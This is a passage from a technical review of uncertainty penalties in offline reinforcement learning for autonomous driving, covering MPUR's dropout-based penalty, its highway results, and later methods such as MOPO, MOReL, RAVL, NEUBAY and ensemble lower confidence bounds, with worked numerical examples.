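where j runs over all the predicted pixels and the position and velocity values. As z is the same for every mask, the variance measures mainly epistemic uncertainty and leaves out the randomness of other drivers.

The raw figure is hard to use because it depends on the type of output and on how far into the rollout the prediction lies. Henaff and colleagues therefore measured the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of U over the training data for each rollout length t, and replaced U with

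max(0, (U − μₜ) / σₜ)

An uncertainty below the training average thus costs nothing, and anything above it counts in standard deviations.

This normalisation partly addresses two problems from the earlier sections. If dropout underestimates every variance by the same factor, μₜ and σₜ are too small by that factor as well, so the normalised uncertainty does not change. Errors that affect only some actions remain, however, and Henaff and colleagues did not compare the dropout variance with the model's actual errors. Without normalisation, a large λ also pushes the policy towards whatever drivers did most often. In the earlier car-following example, normalising with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would give uncertainties of 0 for easing off and gentle braking, and 5 for hard acceleration. The policy would then brake gently for any λ above 0.34. The penalty still applies to actions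 with above-average uncertainty, which can include sound manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings.

### Braking or swerving

Suppose the car ahead slows down, and the policy can brake or swerve into the next lane. The model predicts the gap to the nearest car one second later, once with each of three dropout masks. After braking, the predictions are 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 metres. After the swerve, which hardly any recorded driver made in such a situation, they are 4, 12 and 20 metres. For simplicity, this example uses the gap as the only output. Across the training data, the variance between masks at this rollout length has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The driving costs are invented.

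| | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted gap | 10.0 m | 12.0 m |
| Variance over the masks | 0.027 | 42.7 |
| Normalised uncertainty | 0 | 21.1 |
| Driving cost | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Driving cost + 0.5 × uncertainty | 0.30 | 10.6 |

The variance for braking is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²)/3, or 0.027. This is below the training mean, so the normalised value is zero. The variance for the swerve is (8² + 0² + 8²)/3, or 42.7, and its normalised value is (42.7 − 0.5)/2, or 21.1. The swerve has the lower driving cost because its average predicted gap is larger. With the uncertainty cost added, braking has the lower total cost for any λ above about 0.01.

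Training adjusts the policy's output a little at a time, following the gradient, instead of choosing from a list like this. If a slightly weaker swerve gave predictions of 5, 12 and 19 metres, the variance would fall to 32.7 and the total cost would fall by about 2.5, so the next update would weaken the swerve.

The penalty is large compared with the driving cost, C. The network that predicts C limits both of the cost's components to values between 0 and 1, so C cannot exceed 1.2 at any step. With λ at 0.5, a state whose uncertainty is 2.4 standard deviations above average receives a penalty of 1.2, equal to the maximum driving cost.

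### Results on the held-out cars

Henaff and colleagues used 80 per cent of the vehicle paths for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent, or about 560 cars, for testing. They trained each policy with three random seeds. In each test drive, the policy replaced one recorded driver, starting from that driver's initial position and speed, while all other cars followed their recorded paths. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

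| Policy | Mean distance (m) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 209.4 | 100.0 |
| MPUR, latent variable with z-dropout | 171.2 | 74.8 ± 3.0 |
| MPUR, latent variable without z-dropout | 166.8 | 71.8 ± 1.0 |
| MPUR, deterministic model | 162.4 | 69.1 ± 1.6 |
| MPER, deterministic model | 157.4 | 63.7 ± 0.5 |
| MPER, latent variable | 70.0 | 4.6 ± 2.1 |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | 87.3 | 16.2 |
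| One-step imitation | 73.8 | 7.3 ± 4.1 |
| No uncertainty cost, latent variable | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| No uncertainty cost, deterministic model | 11.9 | 0.0 |

With the deterministic model, adding the uncertainty cost, with no other change, raised the success rate from 0 to 69.1 per cent. The unpenalised policy did far worse than a car that never steered, braked or accelerated. One-step imitation also did worse than taking no action, and its cars often veered into other lanes.

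MPER, the paper's other new method, trains the policy to keep the whole rollout close to what the recorded driver did. It has no uncertainty term, but it still gives 63.7 per cent with the deterministic model. Most of the improvement over the unpenalised policy therefore seems to come from keeping rollouts near the data, which can be done without an uncertainty estimate. The dropout penalty adds about five percentage points to that and, unlike MPER, does not require the recorded drivers to be good.

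The evidence for z-dropout is mixed. In the main comparison it adds three percentage points, no more than the spread between training runs. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 72.1 per cent with z-dropout and 63.6 without. When Henaff and colleagues drew the latent variables from the network that sees the recorded future, success fell to 30.8 per cent with z-dropout and 19.2 without. This fits their explanation that such variables carry the effects of the recorded actions and mask those of the policy's own actions. That is probably also why MPER, which draws z in the same way, fails with the latent variable.

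For one pair of policies, the paper also gives the costs that the dynamics model predicted.

| | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty cost | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 0.0 |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5 |

The policy that failed every drive had the lower predicted driving cost, because it had found actions for which the model wrongly predicts almost no cost. According to Canziani's notes, the policy drove the model towards predicting entirely black images, which have zero cost because they contain no cars or lane markings. The uncertainty of 1081.2 reveals the error, since the model's predictions for such states varied widely between dropout masks. The penalised policy had a higher predicted cost but stayed in states that the model could predict.

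### What the test left out

Replayed traffic does not brake for the tested car, so some of the crashes would not happen on a real road. The test also favours the recorded drivers, who score 100 per cent partly because the other cars follow the same paths that those drivers avoided at the time.

A more serious limitation, given the penalty's purpose, is that the test cars come from the same road and the same 45 minutes as the training cars. They may even appear in the training images, because Henaff and colleagues split the data by vehicle and each vehicle's images include its neighbours. Unless the split also kept the time periods apart, which they don't mention, the model may have trained on the same moments of traffic seen from the next lane. The results show that the penalty stops a policy from exploiting the model's errors on familiar traffic, but they include no test on another road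 or of a kind of event that the cameras never filmed.

The uncertainty cost also applies only during training. The finished policy drives without the dynamics model and its masks, so it receives no signal that a scene is unfamiliar.

Some of the design choices require test drives. The main results give each method at its best rollout length, and finding that length requires driving many policies in the simulator. Henaff and colleagues also did not report results for any λ other than 0.5.

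### What later researchers kept and changed

Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021), an outside group, tested MPUR on the same recordings in *UMBRELLA*. MPUR had a success rate of 70 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for their own method, 27 per cent for taking no action and zero for one-step imitation. All their highway success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 test drives per method. If so, MPUR succeeded 21 times and UMBRELLA 18, a difference too small to rank the two. But MPUR again did much better than imitation.

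UMBRELLA keeps the latent variable and z-dropout but replaces the trained policy with a planner, which compares many rollouts before each action. It uses an ensemble of two networks in place of dropout masks. It has no explicit uncertainty cost, but a cautious variant plans with whichever network predicts lower rewards. On the highway, this variant succeeded in 53 per cent of drives. It changed lanes less often, and cars replayed from the recordings then ran into it from behind.

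Diehl and colleagues also found a fault in the driving cost, which they converted into a reward. MPUR and the three planners they tested all earned more reward than the human drivers (1.67 to 1.78, against 1.46) but crashed far more often. Their reward was higher mainly because the lane term penalises every lane change, so the humans scored only 0.64 on that term, while MPUR scored 0.90. An uncertainty penalty can't correct this kind of mistake, because the policy scores well on a measure that doesn't match good driving.

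Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, repeated the test with reactive traffic, in which learned policies drove all the other cars. The crash rate of MPUR fell from 25.2 per cent in replay to between about 5 and 10 per cent. Part of that fall may come from the new traffic being easier, since the learned policies are less varied than human drivers. The researchers then used exact equations for the controlled car's position, heading and speed, and a learned model only for its surroundings. With this change, the crash rate was 15.1 per cent in replay and about 1 per cent in reactive traffic.

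Sobal and colleagues also designed a scenario in which the car directly ahead brakes suddenly. MPUR failed, and so did the version with exact equations. Only one method reacted in time, a planner that assumes other cars do not respond to the controlled car and has no uncertainty term in its cost function. In another planner, they left out the uncertainty cost because it made each planning step impractically slow. Even without it, the two planners needed 0.5 and 1.2 seconds for every tenth of a second of driving, while a trained policy needed about a thousandth of a second. One staged event is not enough to rank the methods, but the original test left such events to chance.

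*Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) makes the same assumption about other traffic and replays the recorded cars during training, so only the controlled car needs a model. Agents trained this way did significantly better than those trained with a full dynamics model. The policy has no learned traffic model to exploit, which removes much of the need for an uncertainty cost, but it also never learns how other drivers would respond to its actions.

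Neither Diehl's group nor Sobal's repeated the central comparison of results with and without the penalty. The closest repetition is *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which trained policies for a walking robot inside a learned model, using several penalty weights (λ). Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher predicted reward but visited more uncertain states, as in the highway experiment. A larger λ lowered the predicted reward and narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated performance.

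Henaff kept the name "uncertainty cost" but changed what it measures in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020). The method, DRIL, trains an ensemble of cloned policies and bases the cost on their disagreement about the action, without using a dynamics model. The threshold is a high quantile of the disagreement on the recorded data. Disagreement up to the threshold gets a cost of −1 and anything above it gets +1, so a state slightly above the threshold gets the same cost as one far above it. DRIL is not offline, because the policy has to drive in a simulator to collect these costs.

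DRIL has a theoretical guarantee that MPUR lacks. Under idealised assumptions, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most 3uκεH over H steps, where ε is the training error and u is an upper bound on the damage from one wrong action. The coefficient κ is small if the data cover the familiar states well and the ensemble members disagree strongly everywhere else. Brantley and colleagues calculate κ for a problem with three states, one of which the expert never visits. In that state, each ensemble member's probability of choosing a given action is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12, so κ is about 12. With u = 1, the bound is 36εH, which is lower than the behaviour cloning bound of εH² only for drives of more than 36 steps. If the ensemble members happen to agree about an unfamiliar state, κ becomes very large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

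In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) found a related weakness when they trained DRIL on one or 20 recorded drives in a simulated racing game. With one drive, DRIL beat the best cloned policy by 61 or 112 per cent, depending on which expert supplied the recording. With 20, the advantage shrank, and for one of the two experts a cloned policy was about 7 per cent better than DRIL. These figures are for the best policy saved during training, which the researchers selected by its true game score. For one type of policy, the disagreement almost never crossed the threshold, so nearly every state earned the same reward and the reward could not guide the policy. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation of Complex Multi-Agent Interactions* applied the idea to about 160 hours of driving data with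 5 to 50 road users at a time, and reported that its rollouts matched the real traffic 5 to 50 per cent more closely than those of alternatives.

Driving researchers still use dropout, with modest results as a warning signal. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied it at a rate of 0.1 in one part of a driving planner to predict which plans would lead to a collision. Given one plan that led to a collision and one that did not, the dropout variance ranked them correctly 64 per cent of the time with four passes and 67 per cent with ten, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures do not apply directly to MPUR, which has dropout in every layer and uses the variance of predicted traffic. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) uses the dropout variance to evaluate finished policies. Weighting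 a policy's errors more heavily where its variance was high improved the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results by over 13 per cent.

Driving policies trained inside a learned model are no longer limited to replayed highway traffic. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy trained this way and deployed in the real world. The policy learns to imitate human driving, with a supervising model anchored to future states, which makes it closer to MPER than to MPUR. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses reinforcement learning in a learned simulator to improve an already trained driving policy. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) still uses an uncertainty penalty, in this case to train several vehicles to merge from an on-ramp. It subtracts an ensemble's uncertainty from the reward and ends a rollout early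 when the uncertainty gets too high.

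## Penalising rewards inside a learned dynamics model

MPUR adds up the predicted costs over a fixed number of steps and ignores any later costs. Most other methods that train a policy inside a learned dynamics model also use a critic, which estimates the reward still to come when a rollout ends. They follow the basic procedure of MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an online reinforcement learning method, and add an uncertainty penalty.

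The designer trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the recordings. Each model outputs a normal distribution over the next state and the reward. The program starts from a recorded state and repeats two operations for k steps, often one to five: the current policy chooses an action, and the program draws the next state from one of the models. It subtracts the penalty from each predicted reward and stores the steps in a buffer. The critic and the policy train on both predicted and recorded steps, and the program keeps adding new predicted steps as the policy changes.

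Rollouts start from recorded states because the model is most accurate there, and they stay short so that its errors don't build up. At ten steps per second, a five-step rollout covers half a second of driving, and the critic estimates the return from everything after that.

### MOPO and its lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

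where u estimates the dynamics model's error. They proved that, if u meets a certain condition, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the policy's true return. Training on the penalised reward then raises a guaranteed minimum.

The proof starts with an exact expression for the model's error in the return. At each step of a rollout, it compares the next state that the model predicts with the one that would really follow, and measures both by their true value under the policy. Suppose the model predicts that the car ahead will pull away, which leads to a state worth 8, but the car would really brake, which leads to a state worth 3. With γ at 0.95, the model overstates the return from that point by 0.95 × 5, or 4.75. The discounted sum of these differences along the rollout is, on average, exactly the gap between the model's return and the true one. If the penalty is at least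 as large as the difference at every step, then

true return ≥ expected sum of γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ u(sₜ, aₜ)] in the model

The true values are unknown, so Yu and colleagues use a worst-case bound. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no state's value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ). The penalty is then large enough if λ is γ r_max/(1 − γ) and u is at least the distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, λ is 19, so an uncertainty of just over 0.05 cancels the highest possible reward for a step.

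Yu and colleagues also proved that the learned policy's return is at most 2λε below that of any other policy, where ε is the discounted total of the uncertainty that the other policy would meet in the model. The model should be fairly accurate for the recorded drivers' actions, so the learned policy should do about as well as they did, or better. But the guarantee is loose. With an average uncertainty of only 0.01 per step, ε is 0.2 and 2λε is 7.6, when the highest possible return is 20.

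Both results assume that u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, including those without data. No practical estimator ensures this. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any member of the ensemble predicts, which they say has no theoretical guarantees. The walking-robot study later replaced this predicted variance with ensemble disagreement. In the deterministic simulators that Lu and colleagues used, the largest predicted variance ranked errors nearly as well as the best measure. In traffic, it would also reflect the randomness of other drivers, so the policy would lose reward near unpredictable drivers no matter how many recordings of them there were. Without a guaranteed bound on the error, the λ from the proof may not be the best choice, so the designer has to tune it.

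Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. MOPO averaged 36.7 over 12 datasets, compared with 23.5 for MBPO without a penalty, and scored higher on 11 of them. Two further tests used tasks that differed from the recorded ones. In the first, a half-cheetah recorded while running had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017 points, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 in the best recorded episode. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531 points, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 in the best recorded episode. A penalised policy can therefore go beyond the recorded behaviour, at least in these simulators.

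### Hard boundaries and shorter rollouts

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. It measures uncertainty as the largest distance between the mean predictions of any two ensemble members. When this distance exceeds the threshold, the episode ends with a large negative reward.

If merging into a gap gains 5 points overall but includes one unfamiliar moment with an uncertainty of 3, a graded penalty with λ = 1 leaves the merge worth 2 points, so the policy can still learn it. With a boundary at an uncertainty of 2, the policy never gets past that moment. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of the graded penalty, since it allows a few risky steps on the way back to familiar states. But if the model wrongly predicts a gain of 50, that gain will outweigh the penalty, while the boundary applies whatever the predicted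 reward.

Another option is to cut the rollout short and train only on the steps before the cut. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) adds up the uncertainty along the rollout and stops when the sum passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and every step has an uncertainty of 0.2, the rollout ends at the sixth step, even though each step's uncertainty is well below the threshold. The threshold is the largest uncertainty on any recorded transition, divided by a number α that the designer chooses. On one hopper dataset, the score was 104 with α = 2 but 53 with α = 5, which lowers the threshold and leaves too few predicted steps to learn from.

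Adding this truncation to MOPO raised its average score from 49.4 to 71.3 on a newer version of the 12 datasets. Much of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues give MOPO a score of 32.7 on the hopper dataset just mentioned, whereas Sims and colleagues list 103.5. The MOPO scores that Sims and colleagues list average 70.3 over the same 12 datasets, about one point below the average with truncation.

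Researchers have tried other criteria for the cut. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) rates each step by how consistent it is with the recorded behaviour, multiplies the ratings, and stops the rollout when the product falls below a threshold. With ratings of 0.9 per step and a threshold of 0.5, the rollout ends at the seventh step. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* applies a cut while the dynamics model is still training, so that predictions beyond the threshold do not count towards the model's loss.

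*Beyond Static Datasets* (Agand and Chen, 2026) discards uncertain steps, ends rollouts that stray too far, and reduces the reward of the remaining steps. Removing the filter that measures how closely a step resembles the recordings lowered the score by 61 per cent, while removing the dropout uncertainty lowered it by only 6 per cent, so in this system resemblance to the data mattered much more than the uncertainty estimate. The reward reduction would suit driving poorly because it divides the reward instead of subtracting from it. Dividing a collision's reward of −20 by 2 gives −10, so an uncertain collision is penalised less than a certain one.

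### The edge-of-reach problem

All of these methods penalise rewards because the dynamics model makes errors. However, when Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, most of the policies collapsed. If model error were the only problem, this perfect model would have needed no penalty and given the best policies.

Their explanation concerns what they call edge-of-reach states, which some policy can reach at step k, the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach earlier. The critic's training uses such a state only as a next state s′, whose estimated value forms part of a target, and never as the state s whose value the update corrects.

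A small example has four states, in which a car is 40, 30, 20 or 10 metres behind a stationary lorry. At 40, 30 and 20 metres, the car can hold the gap for a reward of 0.4 or drive on to the next gap for a reward of 1. At 10 metres a crash is unavoidable, so that state is worth −20. The recordings contain only gaps of 40 and 30 metres. A two-step rollout from 40 metres can get no closer than 20 metres, and one from 30 metres can reach 10 metres only at its last step.

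| State | Gap | Does the critic update it? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | Yes | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| B | 30 m | Yes | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| C | 20 m | Yes | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| D | 10 m | No | −20.0 | 10.0 |

The best policy closes the gap to 20 metres and keeps it there, which is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.95) = 8 from C. But suppose the critic's estimate for D is 10. The target for driving on from C is then 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, which is more than 8, and the error passes back to B and A in the same way. The policy therefore learns to drive at the lorry. The dynamics model predicts every gap exactly, so the uncertainty is zero and no penalty applies. No rollout simulates the step after D, when the crash would happen.

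The error can also grow. One network computes all the values, so raising its estimate for C tends to raise its estimate for D. If D's estimate always stays 10 per cent above C's, each update sets C's value to 1 plus 1.045 (0.95 × 1.1) times its old value. Because 1.045 is greater than 1, the value grows without limit.

Sims and colleagues ran the test with MOBILE, a high-scoring method with a penalty based on ensemble disagreement. Every penalty of this kind is zero under the true dynamics, so the result also applies to MOPO and MOReL when they use the same basic procedure. The table gives average D4RL scores over three datasets for each simulated body. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy.

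| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The half-cheetah policies lost little performance, but the walker policies became almost useless. In a separate test, MOPO failed as the learned model was blended with the true one, even with a penalty weight λ of up to 200. Raising λ does not help when the uncertainty it multiplies is close to zero.

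Two further results support the explanation. Without a penalty, the critic's values on one walker dataset rose above 10¹⁰. Values that high would require predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the model predicted 3.96 on average, the same as the true reward. The policy was therefore not exploiting errors in the model. Sims and colleagues also built a simple task in which a point moves across a plane, with exact dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The trained policy moved the point towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state, regardless of the reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

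They conclude that existing penalties work largely by accident. Rollouts end far from the recordings, where uncertainty also tends to be high, so a penalty meant for model errors discourages the policy from reaching the states where rollouts end. The evidence for this step is weaker, as MOPO's penalty had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.49 with the critics' disagreement on three datasets.

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) leaves the predicted rewards alone and makes the targets cautious. It trains several critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

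Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The critics give similar estimates for A, B and C because training corrects them there. Nothing corrects their estimates for D, so these might be 10, 4 and −12. With the lowest estimate, the target for driving on from C is 1 + 0.95 × (−12) = −10.4, so the policy holds its gap. This fails if every critic overestimates D, so RAVL includes a training term that makes the critics' estimates differ more.

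Sims and colleagues say that the benchmark's dynamics models are unusually accurate, and that RAVL may also need a dynamics penalty when the models are less accurate. Keeping the penalty improved the results in their own tests with camera images. Traffic also differs from these simulators because even a perfect model of it would predict random behaviour by other drivers. With such a model, MOPO's penalty would stay above zero because it uses the predicted variance, while a penalty on disagreement between models would fall to zero. But there is no reason to expect MOPO's remaining penalty to be higher at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

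### Longer rollouts as an alternative

According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), lengthening the rollouts reduces the accumulation of value-estimate errors across updates but lets more of the model's own errors accumulate within each rollout.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, build on the edge-of-reach analysis but drop the penalty. In a rollout of H steps, the critic's estimate for the last state has a weight of γᴴ in the value of the first. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps and about 8 per cent after 256, so an error in that estimate matters much less in a long rollout. Their method, NEUBAY, continues each rollout until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recordings, and many rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps. To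 keep the predictions stable, they use 100 dynamics models and normalise the signals inside each network.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets, against 83.6 for the best method with a penalty or similar caution. When the threshold for ending rollouts was lowered from the maximum recorded uncertainty to the 90th percentile, rollouts became shorter, the critic's values rose far above the actual returns, and the average fell to 22.5. This agrees with the explanation by Sims and colleagues, and shows that cutting rollouts at an uncertainty threshold can cause overestimation if the critic has to estimate the return after the cut.

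When Ni and colleagues added a small penalty to the long rollouts, the average score barely changed, at 80.4, but stronger penalties lowered it to 73.1 and 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so long rollouts do not always remove the need for a penalty.

NEUBAY looks less suitable for driving. Its policy has a memory, and each training rollout uses a different member of the model ensemble, so the policy learns to identify during an episode which model fits. In a simple test with two options, only one of which appeared in the recordings, the policy briefly tried the other and kept choosing it if it gave a higher reward. On a road, this would mean trying a manoeuvre among real cars that never appeared in the recordings. NEUBAY was also tested on 15 datasets in which competent but imperfect behaviour covered a narrow range of situations, as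 it probably does in ordinary traffic logs, and was among the best methods on only 3 of them.

### Which driving methods have the problem

The edge-of-reach problem arises only when short rollouts start from recorded states and a critic learns from its own value estimate for each rollout's last state. MPUR uses such rollouts but has no critic, so it should not have the problem. This is inferred from the two designs, because Sims and colleagues did not test any driving methods.

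Without a critic, training can miss consequences that come after the rollout ends. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a chain of states in which a greedy policy is optimal over H steps but not over the whole episode. On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 75 metres ahead is still 15 metres short of it after a two-second rollout. By then the car can no longer stop in time, but the rollout contains no collision. MPUR's safety zone gets longer with speed, which gives some warning.

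In *Marrying Motion Forecasting and Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Pande and Wu trained a policy on 60,000 steps of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, with random noise added to the autopilot's actions. In their dynamics model, an ensemble of small networks predicts the controlled car's steering angle, speed, distance from the route and heading error. A separate forecasting network predicts the positions of nearby vehicles from their past positions and lidar, a laser scan of the surroundings. With this split, neither part has to model how the view from a moving car changes while other cars move too.

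The reward has a penalty for each part:

R = α × speed − β × distance from route − infractions − η u_v − ω u_f

The term u_v is the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions, as in MOReL, and u_f is the sum of the standard deviations that the forecasting network predicts for the other vehicles. Pande and Wu trained the policy on five-step rollouts with proximal policy optimisation, which also learns a value estimate.

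The policy completed 24 of 25 drives on a straight, empty road, 4 of 25 on an empty road with a turn, and 1 of 25 on a straight road with traffic. An imitation policy completed all 25 drives in each test without traffic. The learned policy entered turns too fast and ended up in the oncoming lane, and in traffic it drove into the cars ahead.

Pande and Wu blame the short rollouts. Every rollout started at a safe distance from the car ahead, so five steps probably never included a collision, and the policy had no incentive to slow down. The value estimate should have accounted for later collisions, but training rarely reached the states where this was needed. These states resemble D in the example, although this algorithm updates its critic differently and its values need not explode. Pande and Wu suggest longer rollouts or better-tuned penalty weights. They trained no policy without the penalties,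 so their results don't show whether the penalties helped. The policy sometimes braked when it drifted off the road, which the autopilot never did in the data.

A penalty can also apply to a learned reward when there is no learned dynamics model. In *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) train a policy in a simulation that replays recorded city traffic and moves the controlled car by fixed equations. The reward comes from a network that learned to score the human driver's path above alternative paths. The network has little basis for scoring situations unlike those in the recordings, so its errors could mislead the policy just as a dynamics model's errors can.

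Each action is a planned path of 80 points covering eight seconds. The program scores every point ten times with different dropout masks, then subtracts 1.5 times the dropout uncertainty from the average score. If we ignore the constant noise term, a point with an average of 2.0 and a variance of 0.1 gets a final score of 1.85, while one with an average of 2.4 and a variance of 0.8 gets 1.2.

A critic then scores the policy's path and up to 230,000 sampled alternatives, and the policy learns to imitate the one with the highest value. Picking the highest of so many estimates favours overestimated paths. But the policy then drives in the simulation, and the rewards it collects there can correct the critic. The simulation also doesn't stop after a few steps, so the edge-of-reach problem doesn't arise in its original form.

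Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large dataset of city driving. With replayed traffic, their system scored 0.81 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.36 for an imitation policy with the same network and 0.84 for PLUTO, a leading imitation planner. It avoided at-fault collisions in 94 per cent of test scenes, about the same as PLUTO's 93. Much of its lead over the imitation policy with the same network comes from a final step that checks and smooths the planned path using hand-written rules. On the validation scenes, the system scored 0.46 without that step and 0.84 with it. Zeng and colleagues reported no comparisons that removed the uncertainty penalty or changed its weight, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

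## Penalising value estimates without a dynamics model

A critic can learn from the recordings alone, without a dynamics model or rollouts. This avoids the edge-of-reach problem, but the Bellman target still contains the critic's estimate for π(s′), an action that may be absent from the data. Designers can train several critics and subtract their disagreement from the estimate to make it more cautious. They can also skip the uncertainty estimate and either lower the values of unrecorded actions or keep the policy close to recorded driving.

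### The lower confidence bound

With critics Q₁ to Q_N, the lower confidence bound of an action is

Q_LCB(s, a) = mean of the Qᵢ(s, a) − β × standard deviation of the Qᵢ(s, a)

where β is the penalty weight. Suppose five critics score two lane changes. The familiar one is into a 40-metre gap at steady speed. The unfamiliar one is into a 12-metre gap while the car behind is approaching fast.

| Lane change | Critics' values | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 1 |
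|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.14 | 7.86 |
| Unfamiliar | 4, 7, 9, 12, 13 | 9.0 | 3.29 | 5.71 |

The unfamiliar lane change has the higher mean, but the familiar one has the higher lower bound for any β above about 0.32.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the argument for choosing the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose every true value lies within β standard deviations of the critics' mean. The chosen action is then worth at least its own lower bound, which is no lower than the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most 2β standard deviations below its true value. The maximum loss therefore depends only on how uncertain the critics are about the best action, not on their errors about the others. With β = 3, the loss is at most 0.85 if the familiar lane change is the best action. If the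 unfamiliar one is best, the limit is 19.7, too loose to be useful. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded actions even when their true value is high.

The assumption that all true values lie within the bounds gets harder to meet as the number of actions grows. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) describes a controller that uses a weight of 3 and compares several hundred actions before each decision. If its critic is calibrated, the expected return of any one action has a 99.87 per cent chance of exceeding its lower bound. But with 300 actions and independent errors, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one bound was too high, and the search is more likely to choose an action whose bound is too high.

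Some methods use the lowest of the critics' values instead, which *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) interprets as another lower confidence bound. If the critics' values are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04 below. The number of critics acts as the penalty weight, so a strong penalty takes a lot of computation. SAC-N needed up to 500 critics on some datasets. Its successor, EDAC, needs far fewer because it adds a training term that makes the critics differ more.

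### Shared and independent targets

The critics can learn from separate targets or from a common one. With independent targets, each critic uses its own estimate for the next state:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← r + γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

With a shared target, all critics learn the same cautious number:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← r + γ Q_LCB(s′, π(s′))

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that the shared target can raise values instead of lowering them, even though applying the penalty at every update makes it look safer.

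Their proof treats the critics as infinitely wide networks, for which the result of training has an exact formula. Each critic's value for an action is the sum of a part determined by the data and a weighted sum of leftovers from its random initialisation. Some coefficients in the weighted sum can be negative, because raising a network's output for one input can lower it for another. Suppose two unrelated leftovers each have a standard deviation of 1 across the critics, and their coefficients are 1 and −1.5. With independent targets, the penalty is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, which can never be negative. With a shared target, the penalty is instead the weighted sum of the standard deviations, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so subtracting it raises the value by 0.5.

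Ghasemipour and colleagues then simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics. In 221 of them, the shared target produced such a bonus for at least one action. The fault can therefore occur without infinitely wide networks, but the simulations do not measure how often it occurs in real tasks.

Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, MSG, uses independent targets and applies the lower bound only when it updates the policy. They tested it on recordings of a simulated four-legged "ant" moving through a maze, where the only reward is for reaching the goal. On two datasets from the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. With four critics it scored 46.8 and 58.2. The shared-target versions, which differed from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely on the harder mazes with either number of critics. The MSG scores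 are somewhat inflated because they are the best of several settings for each dataset.

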